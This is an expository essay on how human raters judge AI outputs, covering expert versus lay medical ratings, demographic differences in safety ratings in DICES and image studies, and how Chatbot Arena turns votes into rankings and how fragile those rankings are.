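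The physicians' scores clearly separated the three models, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and how well it conveyed urgency, and lowest for potential harm. Lay raters scored all three favourably and barely distinguished between them. Physicians flagged invented facts in only one of 450 ratings, so the lay raters can't have overlooked many.

Physicians and laypeople answered different questions, so their ratings don't establish that laypeople can't tell better medical advice from worse. Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while laypeople rated how trustworthy, practical and easy to understand the answers were. All three models may write clearly even if their advice differs in quality. Unlike the raters in Google's translation study, the two groups didn't share a scale, so the difference between their ratings could come as much from the questions as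 from the raters. Afolabi and colleagues also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens (a little over 200 words), which may have lowered its score for completeness.

The study is also very small. It had only ten lay raters, so each supplied a tenth of every lay average. Their mean age was about 25, nine lived in Europe, and all had a degree or were studying for one, so they don't represent patients in general. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training.

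The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. This is plausible because fuller answers are often longer and more technical. However, comparing five physician scores with three lay scores for each of three models gives 45 possible correlations, each based on 30 questions. About two of them would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

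Surveys of attitudes provide broader but less direct evidence. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 63% of Americans considered AI health information at least somewhat reliable, and another in which 94% of doctors worried about patients turning to AI for medical guidance. These are opinions about AI in general, and someone can hold either one without being able to recognise a bad answer.

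### When expert ratings should count for more

Expert ratings of medical accuracy deserve priority because they are more likely to be right and can be checked against other evidence. If a physician says an answer gives the wrong dose, anyone can look up the dose. Another reason to consult experts, given by DeLucia and colleagues, is that patients can't see what an answer leaves out. An answer may correctly describe a drug's benefits but omit a dangerous interaction with another drug. A patient could reasonably rate it as clear and trustworthy, because nothing in the text suggests anything is missing.

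A medical qualification doesn't guarantee the relevant knowledge, as the MedQADE physicians acknowledged when they abstained on questions outside their field. Patients can judge better than physicians whether they understand a medical answer, and accurate advice does little good if they don't. But a rating from 1 to 5 is a weak measure of understanding, because people can think they have understood when they haven't. A better test would be to ask lay readers what they would do next and have a physician check their replies.

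No judgment of a short story is correct in the way that a drug dose can be. Trained readers may be better at predicting which stories literary magazines will accept, and general readers at predicting which books will sell. Researchers could test both predictions, but a group's success at one wouldn't make its taste correct for the other purpose. An evaluator who gives experts' ratings of fiction extra weight is choosing a standard and should state which one.

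Accuracy and taste can't always be separated. For example, a chatbot could urge a distressed user to see a doctor immediately or keep the conversation going first. Which is better depends partly on facts about what helps and partly on how much risk a clinician is willing to accept, and clinicians differ about that.

### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Three certified psychiatrists disagreed widely when they rated AI responses to invented messages about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages, and each psychiatrist independently rated all 360 responses on eight aspects of safety and quality.

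Jafari and colleagues measured agreement among the psychiatrists with the intraclass correlation, a statistic for ratings on a scale, and found values from 0.087 to 0.295. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. Agreement was highest for responses about ADHD and lowest for those about suicide and self-harm, although experts might be expected to share clearer rules for an emergency. On one of the eight aspects, another measure of agreement was negative, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict.

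Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. Replacing one psychiatrist with another who scores 1.69 points higher would raise the average of a three-person panel by 0.56 points, even though the AI's responses were the same. In interviews, the psychiatrists described three approaches: one put safety first, another put keeping the user engaged first, and a third emphasised the user's cultural background. A response that firmly urges the user to get help might therefore score well under one approach and poorly under another.

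Averaging the ratings hides disagreement among experts. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean as three ratings of 3, so a reward model trained on the averages can't distinguish a response that divides experts from one they all find mediocre. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the individual ratings so that developers can learn from the disagreement.

Differences in clinical approach may not explain all of the low agreement. One psychiatrist may simply have been harsher than the others. Agreement statistics also drop when the rated items differ little, and AI models may answer suicidal users in similar ways, for instance by recommending a crisis line. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each approach is in the profession.

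Experts also disagree in ordinary clinical work. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder, and an analysis that found clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The case for giving experts priority is weaker where their judgments have such a poor record. A larger panel wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because its average would depend on how many members favoured each approach, just as the fiction scores depend on the mix of readers.

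### Criteria written by experts and by lay users

People who choose the rating criteria can affect a score without rating anything themselves. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for judging AI answers. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks, first after seeing only the request to the AI and again after reading its answer. Five language models also wrote criteria for the same tasks.

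Experts mostly wrote criteria about facts and long-term benefit, such as whether an explanation would leave a student with a misconception. Lay users cared more about presentation and whether they could use the answer right away. The language models produced mostly procedural checks that the answer met the task's immediate requirements. After reading the answers, experts added criteria in response to errors, and lay users in response to gaps. The three sets of criteria also became more alike, because all of them began to cover features visible in the answers.

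That convergence is a reason to have experts write some criteria before they see any output. Criteria based on a flawed answer can reproduce its flaws, a risk that Szymanski and colleagues consider especially serious when language models write the criteria. Their interview study describes what people wrote, but it doesn't establish that scores based on the experts' criteria would be more accurate.

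The criteria behind a label also matter when AI graders are used, because they can give the same label as clinicians for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues found that AI graders and clinicians fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of the answers that both had called incomplete. In one case, the clinician marked an answer about pregnancy incomplete because it did not warn about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI grader marked it incomplete because it did not warn about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who fixed only the omission the grader found would still have an answer that the clinician considered unsafe.

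Szymanski and colleagues propose using experts, lay users and language models at different stages of an evaluation. An evaluator could, for example, require a minimum accuracy score from experts before considering the lay ratings. Suppose one dietary answer scores 2 for accuracy with dietitians and 5 for clarity with users, while another scores 4 and 3. Both average 3.5, but a minimum accuracy score of 3 would eliminate the first. An evaluator who applied a similar rule to short stories would have to explain why experts' taste should eliminate a story that general readers enjoy.

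## Chatbot safety judged by different groups and by safety specialists

Whether a chatbot's reply is safe depends partly on facts, such as whether a claim is false, and partly on what a person finds offensive or risky. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety judgements in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Each conversation has at least 60 raters, compared with the three to five typically used in safety evaluations, which is enough to compare how different groups judged the same reply.

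The conversations came from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
| Raters removed as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123, or 104 after the removals |
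| Safety questions per conversation | 24 | 16 |

The raters were paid contractors. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, which combined three age groups with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Every rater judged every conversation. Equal groups make comparisons easier, but the average rating across all raters doesn't estimate the opinion of the American public.

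Raters answered No, Yes or Unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single Yes made the rater's overall label Unsafe. If there was no Yes but at least one Unsure, the label was Unsure, and if every answer was No, it was Safe. Because a single Yes is enough, a rater who wrongly answers Yes to 1% of questions at random would label about 15% of harmless conversations Unsafe with 16 questions, and 21% with 24.

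### One conversation and several verdicts

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from DICES-350 in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 chose Unsafe, 35 Safe and 8 Unsure.

This conversation counts as unsafe if the cut-off is more than half of raters, but safe if it is two-thirds. At a cut-off of 60%, the verdict depends on whether the total includes Unsure ratings, because the Unsafe share is 59% with them and 64% without them.

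The verdict also depends on who rates. Only 36% of the 25 White raters chose Unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. In a pool made up only of these two groups, Unsafe would win a majority once Black raters supplied more than about 42% of the ratings. This table shows how often a panel of five would call the reply unsafe if its members came at random from large pools with the same shares:

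| Rule for calling the reply unsafe | All raters | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five says Unsafe | 99% | 89% | over 99% |
| At least three of five | 66% | 25% | 83% |
| All five | 7% | 1% | 16% |

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so its ethnic gap is probably wider than usual, but close votes are common. In an earlier study, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of the 990 conversations. About a quarter had nearly as many Safe as Unsafe votes, so a panel of five raters would reach an almost random verdict on them.

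### Gender, ethnicity and age

Homan and colleagues looked for patterns across all 1,340 conversations using a multilevel model, which estimates a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation. Without those baselines, one very strict rater could make a whole group look strict.

Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to ratings. Women and men probably rated differently, but the estimated probability that the difference was large was only 38%. Combinations of ethnicity and gender had stronger effects. South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters to choose Safe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to choose Unsafe. Grouping all women together, or all Asian raters, would partly cancel out these differences.

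Some of the other combinations rest on very few people, and only ten raters were Indigenous. The model estimated that Indigenous raters' chance of choosing Unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that specialists considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. Indigenous raters without a college education seemed about three times as likely as comparable White raters to choose Unsafe, but the plausible range, from 0.79 to 15.71 times, includes no difference.

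The paper contradicts itself on age. The results section reports that older raters gave fewer Safe ratings, but a figure caption and the discussion report that younger raters chose Unsafe more often. In the lynching example, the figures were 55% for Generation Z and 67% for Generation X and older, but one conversation can't show the overall direction of the age difference.

### What Unsure hides

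Just over 60% of the 36,400 overall ratings in DICES-350 were Safe, 33% were Unsafe and 6% were Unsure. The 6% figure understates how often raters answered Unsure, because a rating with one Yes and fifteen Unsure answers still counts as Unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues chart the three labels by gender and ethnicity but don't report whether any group chose Unsure more often than chance would explain.

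Such a difference could distort other comparisons. Homan and colleagues coded Safe as 0, Unsure as 1 and Unsafe as 2, so their model counts an Unsure answer as mild concern, and they describe some groups by their chance of not choosing Safe. A group that often failed to understand the conversations would then look more worried about safety. The form's first question asked whether the conversation was comprehensible and on a familiar topic. An evaluator could use those answers to separate raters who lacked the background to judge from raters who understood a reply and still couldn't decide.

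### Removing "unreliable" raters

The 19 people removed from DICES-350 were 15% of its raters, so removing them could itself cause a selection effect. To find raters who rushed, Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each one took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time per conversation, which was 120 seconds. They also looked for people who gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues list two other warning signs, unusually long times and unusually frequent disagreement with other raters. Researchers inspected the suspicious cases by hand before removing anyone.

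Each of these criteria can flag careless raters, but some can also flag sincere ones. Someone who believes a chatbot's words can't hurt anybody would honestly label all 350 conversations Safe, and could do so quickly because there would be no violations to classify. Disagreement is the riskiest criterion because people with a rare opinion disagree with the majority by definition. Removing them also raises inter-rater agreement, which may make the remaining ratings look more trustworthy than they are.

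The filter affected some groups more than others. Comparing the pool before and after shows that it removed 14 of 61 men (23%) and 5 of 62 women (8%). It removed none of the 22 Latine raters and 17% to 21% of each other ethnic group. Chance alone would seldom produce a gender gap this wide, but this is the widest of several possible comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. The men may have been more careless, or more of them may have held unpopular views.

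If all 19 flagged raters had called the lynching conversation Safe, 61 of 123 raters (49.6%) would have called it Unsafe, and the majority verdict would have flipped. If all 19 had called it Unsafe, the Unsafe share would have been 65%. Across all of DICES-350, the same two extremes would put the Unsafe share between 28% and 43%, instead of the published 33%. The dataset's published totals include the flagged raters, so other researchers should be able to replace these bounds with the actual figures.

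Keeping every rater doesn't work well either, because some are inconsistent. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated their study after four months with 19 of the original raters. Eleven contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. As with the fiction readers, asking people to rate some items twice would help separate real opinions from careless answers, and it is fairer than comparing their answers with other people's. It wouldn't catch someone who clicks Safe every time without reading, so an evaluator would also need attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer.

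### Specialists were stricter than the crowd

Google's in-house trust and safety specialists, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, also labelled DICES-350. One specialist labelled each conversation and explained the choice, and a pool of five then verified the label. Approving a colleague's label may be easier than challenging it, so this procedure provides less independent evidence than six separate votes.

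The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Aroyo and colleagues had tried to sample safe and unsafe conversations evenly. If the specialists had labelled half of the 350 conversations unsafe, the crowd would have labelled about 60% of that half safe.

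Part of the gap comes from the majority rule, which labels a reply safe even if 45% of the crowd considers it unsafe. Lowering the cut-off would bring the crowd's verdicts closer to the specialists' on some conversations, but it would also add to the 4% where the crowd was stricter.

The rest could come from raters missing problems or having different standards, as with crowd workers and professional translators. A rater may not notice that a reply endorses a product, or may notice and see nothing wrong with it. To tell which, an evaluator could show raters the specialists' written explanations and ask them to judge again. Raters who had missed a problem would probably change their answer, while those with different standards would mostly keep theirs.

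### Images that specialists passed

A later study of AI-generated images found the opposite pattern. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited 630 people through Prolific, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. These participants rated 1,000 images, each shown with the text prompt that produced it. Five professional raters trained in safety policy had already judged every image. For 25% of the images, most of the professionals judged the image safe but the diverse pool judged it unsafe.

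Disagreement was highest for images involving bias, such as one from the prompt "beautiful secretary". Safety policies may cover stereotypes less fully than blood or nudity. The professionals may also have had less personal experience of the stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues had no information about the professionals' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effects of training and personal experience.

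The selection of images exaggerates how much the professionals missed. The images came from a public contest to find unsafe pictures, so someone had already objected to each one. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that divided the professionals or that the professionals had passed despite the objection. As a result, the professionals had passed about 76% of the study's images, compared with 47% of the contest's. If the diverse pool objected to passed images at the same rate throughout the contest, the 25% would fall to about 15%. It would probably fall further, because the professionals were unanimous on a larger share of the images they passed in the contest.

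The scoring also made the diverse pool stricter. Its members rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, and Rastogi and colleagues used the higher rating, whereas the professionals gave only one judgement. Women averaged 1.08 for harm to themselves and 1.33 for harm to others, and men averaged 0.85 and 1.24. The contrast with DICES therefore doesn't prove that specialists are strict about text and lenient about images.

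*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report on the images, compared the professionals with two automatic safety classifiers. All three agreed in passing 68% of the bias images, but only 38% of the sexually explicit ones and 35% of the violent ones. The classifiers would therefore have missed most of the bias images that the professionals passed.

### How large the group differences are

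In the image study, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher personal harm score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with Generation X. Age mattered much more when Petrova and colleagues asked people which chatbot they preferred, so a trait that affects one kind of rating may have little effect on another.

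These modest differences can still change which images a panel flags. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly simulated two panels, one of five raters from a single group and one of five raters from outside it. Of the 450 bias images, panels of South Asian, Latine or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel usually passed.

Combinations of traits again revealed more than single traits. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an index that divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A value of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the method shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculates the index. For the images, the index was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.38 for Black raters from Generation Z. Even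 in the younger group, agreement within the group was only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so its members often disagreed.

The sceptics' main argument rests on that individual variation. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a text, using five datasets that included DICES-350. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but giving it an ID number for the rater helped far more. For people who were not in the training data, demographics added almost nothing to what the model could predict from the text alone. The improvement for people in the training data came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which let the model identify them individually.

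The multilevel results for DICES fit this view. Baselines for individual raters and conversations explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Adding combinations of traits, which Homan and colleagues emphasise, barely improved the model's overall fit, leaving the figure at 60.4%. These results don't settle the question in the sceptics' favour, because a rater's baseline already absorbs any effect of belonging to a group.

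*PluriHarms* (2026) found that raters' traits had similarly small effects on how harmful they rated prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. The paper reasonably defends these low figures by noting that most of the variation lies between prompts, which raters' traits cannot explain. If prompts accounted for four-fifths of the variation, for example, the 2.3% would be about 12% of the rest.

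Both sides can be right because one is concerned with individual ratings and the other with averages. Someone who guessed that the Black rater in each pair would give the higher harm score would do little better than chance. Averaged over many raters, though, the same tendency can move an image's score across a cut-off. The sceptics' results are a good reason to recruit people rather than have a language model impersonate "a Black woman from Generation Z", but they don't show that the composition of the rater pool is irrelevant.

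The size and direction of demographic effects also depend on the content being rated. *Who and What?* (2026) describes the evidence on demographics as mixed and argues for studying raters and items together. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. Adding members of the targeted group to a rater pool could therefore lower toxicity ratings for posts about some groups and raise them for posts about others.

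## Chatbot Arena's volunteer voters

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, relies on volunteers who ask their own questions. The contractors and Prolific participants who rated safety were instead paid to rate items that researchers had chosen. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became the company LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

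A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and then vote that one model is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's FAQ, votes cast when the names are visible don't count toward the ranking.

Voting is optional and unpaid, and LMArena told users there was "no pressure to vote if you're unsure which answer is better". The vote counts don't show abstention, where a visitor reads two answers and leaves without voting, or nonresponse, where a visitor never votes at all.

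### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and derives the chance that one beats another from the difference. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, the formula for models with ratings R_A and R_B is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. This method can compare two models even if they were never paired. If A beats C two times out of three, and C beats B two times out of three, A is about 240 points ahead of B, and the formula predicts that A would win 80% of votes between them.

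The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so someone has to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and 40 choose A, 20 choose B, 20 choose "tie" and 20 choose "both are bad".

| Rule | Wins for A | Wins for B | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only votes for A or B | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Count a tie as half a win each, drop "both are bad" | 50 | 30 | 89 |
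| Count both as half a win each | 60 | 40 | 70 |

Arena has traditionally used the last rule. A participant in *Human level representation*, an undated discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out that "tie" and "both are bad" had the same effect on the ratings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which each win counts twice and each tie counts once as a win and once as a loss, which is equivalent to giving each model half a win for a tie.

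The rule probably still applies to ordinary comparisons. LMArena has since replaced its ranking software and published the new code, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which goes back to July 2025, lists no change to how ties or "both are bad" votes count. The changelog covers only notable updates, so a small adjustment might not be listed.

Arena uses a different rule for comparisons that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. Since March 2026, it has converted 10% of chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models, and in May it began counting the votes from them. It discards the comparison if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from these chats is for A or B. If 100 such users had the same opinions as the 100 voters above, and the 40 without a preference skipped, adding the other 60 votes would raise A's lead from 70 points to 89. The gap between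 two models' scores therefore depends partly on how many of their votes come from each type of comparison.

Counting "both are bad" as half a win for each model also loses information, because two excellent answers and two useless ones both leave the ratings unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built from Arena votes, instead gives a model 0 for "both are bad" and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, A would average 0.50 and B 0.30. These scores show that users were often dissatisfied, but they don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which one side's loss is the other's win.

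A proposal in the Hugging Face thread was to count "both are bad" as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI and list that AI's rating for comparison. This wouldn't work as stated, because a competitor that always wins has no finite Bradley-Terry rating. The imaginary AI would have to lose sometimes, for instance whenever a voter found at least one answer acceptable, and its rating would then measure the voters' standards.

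### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Those standards seem to have risen quickly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Arena's public log of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept the 1,260,967 votes on pairs in which neither model had changed. These models included dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 and others that anyone could download. They excluded names like gemini-pro, because a company can replace the model behind such a name without telling users.

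The analysis gave each of the 2,231 model pairs its own baseline, so it measured only how votes on the same two models changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. "Both are bad" votes became more common in all fourteen, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

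The fourteen pairs are a useful check because the main estimate combines many short periods. 92% of the votes date from 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that was on the site for only about two months. The rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month, among the few pairs that stayed at least six months, so the direction of the rise is more certain than its exact speed.

Across the whole site, the share barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that an average model from the last month would be expected to score 78% against an average model from the first. Better answers and harsher voters had roughly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the overall share could miss the models' progress.

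In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those for A or B) showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Voters therefore did not become worse at telling the models apart that year. The evidence for a stable ranking is weaker for 2023, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models.

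Harsher verdicts can still shrink the gaps between ratings, because "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of decisive votes and ties stay at 19% of all votes. If "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's lead falls from about 77 points to 68. But the order of the models should hardly change. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu recalculated the ratings from decisive votes alone, the correlation with the original ratings was 0.999.

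### A changing pool or changing standards

The rise could have come from new people joining the site or from existing voters becoming harder to please. To distinguish these explanations, Chen, Zheng and Zhu set a baseline for both each voter and each pair, so that they compared voters' verdicts with the same voters' earlier ones. They also looked separately at each voter's first recorded vote.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
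|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | 1.71 points |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The second and third rows would be close to zero if only the pool of voters had changed. The second row covers 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, and the third covers only 1,292, so its estimate of 2.30 is much less precise. The last row shows that newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Someone who first voted in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair than someone who first voted in May 2023. Newcomers had presumably tried ChatGPT or other assistants before Arena and come to expect more.

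However, a "voter" in this log is a network address, which Arena scrambles before publishing the data. Everyone in a university library may share one address. If enthusiastic students graduate and sceptical ones replace them, votes from that address become harsher although nobody has changed their standards. A person who votes at home and then on a phone can also appear as two voters, so some of the "newcomers" may be experienced voters on a new connection.

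These errors make the two explanations harder to tell apart, but they can't create a rise if neither the pool of voters nor any voter's standards changed. Shared addresses should also be among the most active, and when Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed the most active 1% of addresses, the rise for the same voter was still 1.83 points a month.

Harder prompts are the main alternative explanation. The log doesn't include the prompts' text, but it records their language and length, and an AI model had labelled every prompt for features such as complexity and specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these and for the length of the conversation lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Among easy, single-question English prompts, the rise was still 1.30 points. Voters may have learned to ask trickier questions in ways that the labels didn't capture, and a person who judged the same pair twice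 would usually have written a different prompt each time.

Changes to the website could matter too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found 56 changes to the voting page's code, but the rise continued between changes, at 1.03 points a month. In the last week of the log, daily traffic jumped by about 30%, and the share of "both are bad" votes also jumped, by an unspecified amount. New voters may have changed the result that week. Leaving that week out lowers the main estimate to 1.56 points.

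The evidence that individual voters became harsher is fairly strong, but the reason is less clear. They may expect better answers than before, or they may notice more mistakes in answers of the same quality. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually. Showing voters answers with known errors would help distinguish the two explanations, because more observant voters would catch more of the errors, while more demanding voters would also reject answers without errors.

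Evaluators can correct for much of the drift without knowing its cause. Seventeen of 18 frequently judged models appeared to get worse, as "both are bad" votes in their comparisons rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly drift from comparisons that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. A company that tracks user satisfaction could do the same by keeping a few old, unchanged models in its surveys.

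### Comparisons that end without a vote

The public log contains only comparisons that ended in a vote, and the available totals don't show how many ended without one. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a marketing company's guide, repeats Arena's figure of about 60 million conversations a month and gives a total of 5.78 million votes on text answers by April 2026. All the text votes since 2023 would equal less than a tenth of one month's conversations. This fraction is not the share of comparisons that end in a vote, because many conversations are chats with one model or requests for images, and the ranking leaves out some votes.

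Suppose the 100 votes in the earlier example came from 400 comparisons. A has a 70-point lead among those who voted. If the other 300 people would have favoured B by about 23 points, the models would be tied across all 400. If those 300 didn't vote because they had no preference, counting each of their comparisons as half a win for each model would cut A's lead to about 17 points.

Missing votes could also explain part of the rise in "both are bad". For example, a person might see 100 comparisons a year, dislike both answers in 25 of them, and vote in 60 of the other 75. Suppose this person clicks "both are bad" for 11 of the 25 in the first year and 18 in the second, and leaves without voting on the rest. The recorded share of "both are bad" votes then rises from 15.5% to 23.1%, about as much as in the fourteen pairs, although the person's standards haven't changed.

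Comparing voters with themselves doesn't exclude the possibility that they changed when they choose to vote. The change would have to be large, though, and would also have to affect people casting their first recorded vote. If users were only learning to use the button, newcomers in 2024 should have voted much like newcomers in 2023. Arena could check by publishing how many times each pair of models appeared, including the times nobody voted.

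The comparisons that Arena inserts into ordinary chats offer another way to study missing votes, because they reach people who came for an answer rather than to judge models. Arena reports that these users write longer prompts and ask about coding more often. It also found that they favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when the model used earlier in the chat was from the same company. Arena now corrects for both tendencies. Its announcement doesn't include the share of users who skipped the vote, which would be the most useful number for estimating a selection effect.

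Arena also removes some votes after people have cast them. In July 2025 it limited how often very common prompts could count, which eliminated about 10% of votes. That September it began excluding people with statistically unusual voting patterns in order to remove arbitrary votes. This filter may also exclude sincere people with uncommon tastes, as may have happened with the raters removed from DICES. Arena's description doesn't include the number of people excluded.

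### Two votes that changed first place

Huang and colleagues searched a public sample of 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would put a different model first. Removing two votes, about 0.003% of the sample, moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

The two votes were unusual because in both, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Each vote pulls on a Bradley-Terry rating in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the predicted chance of winning, so a surprising result has more influence than an expected one. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning pulls nearly twice as hard as a loss in an even match (0.95 compared with 0.50).

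Discarding such votes just because they are surprising would be a mistake. An AI judge assessed both choices as atypical of what users would prefer, but the voters may have had a good reason to choose the weaker model's answer to their prompt. Huang and colleagues use the method to find influential votes to inspect, and don't propose deleting them.

Their result is also a worst case, since losing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The search succeeded because the leading models were nearly equal. The same happens in contests without raters, as when removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of American professional teams.

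Missing votes can distort a ranking more when non-voters' preferences differ from voters' than when votes are lost at random. Suppose the top two models are one rating point apart, so that the leader would win 50.14% of votes between them. If three-quarters of comparisons end without a vote, including the missing votes would reverse the order if non-voters' preference for the leader were 0.2 percentage points weaker than voters'. Collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't remove this bias.

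Arena now publishes, next to each model's rank, the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. For example, suppose model A's rating is between 1490 and 1510, model B's is between 1515 and 1535, and model C's is between 1500 and 1520. Model A ranks below B but could be above or below C, so it could be second or third. The published rank ranges reflect only chance variation among the votes Arena counts, not any bias from people who left without voting.

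### Choosing prompts and choosing raters

Arena's "Expert" ranking is based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. Arena does not select the voters for expertise. It sorts prompts in the same way to build eight occupational rankings, including one for medicine and healthcare. A medical prompt could come from a surgeon, a student revising for an exam or a worried parent, and their votes count equally.

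Admitting only clinicians or only scientists would change the questions as well as the voters, because professionals ask about their own work. If the models then ranked differently than on Arena, this alone wouldn't show that experts reward different qualities, since one model might be better at the questions experts ask.

Expert raters compared the answers of six models on MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions, and the resulting ranking was far harder to overturn than Arena's. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and the carefully written questions explain the difference. They also analysed versions of both rankings in which AI models did the judging, which helps separate the effect of the raters from that of the questions.

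| Ranking | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |

Even when both rankings used AI judges, overturning the MT-bench ranking required removing about 90 times as large a share of the votes. Replacing AI judges with experts on MT-bench raised the share by a factor of only 1.6, so most of the difference between the two rankings probably comes from the questions and the models. MT-bench compares only six models, so first and second place are likely to be further apart than on a list with dozens. A ranking that is hard to overturn isn't necessarily more accurate, since a panel with a strong shared bias could produce one.

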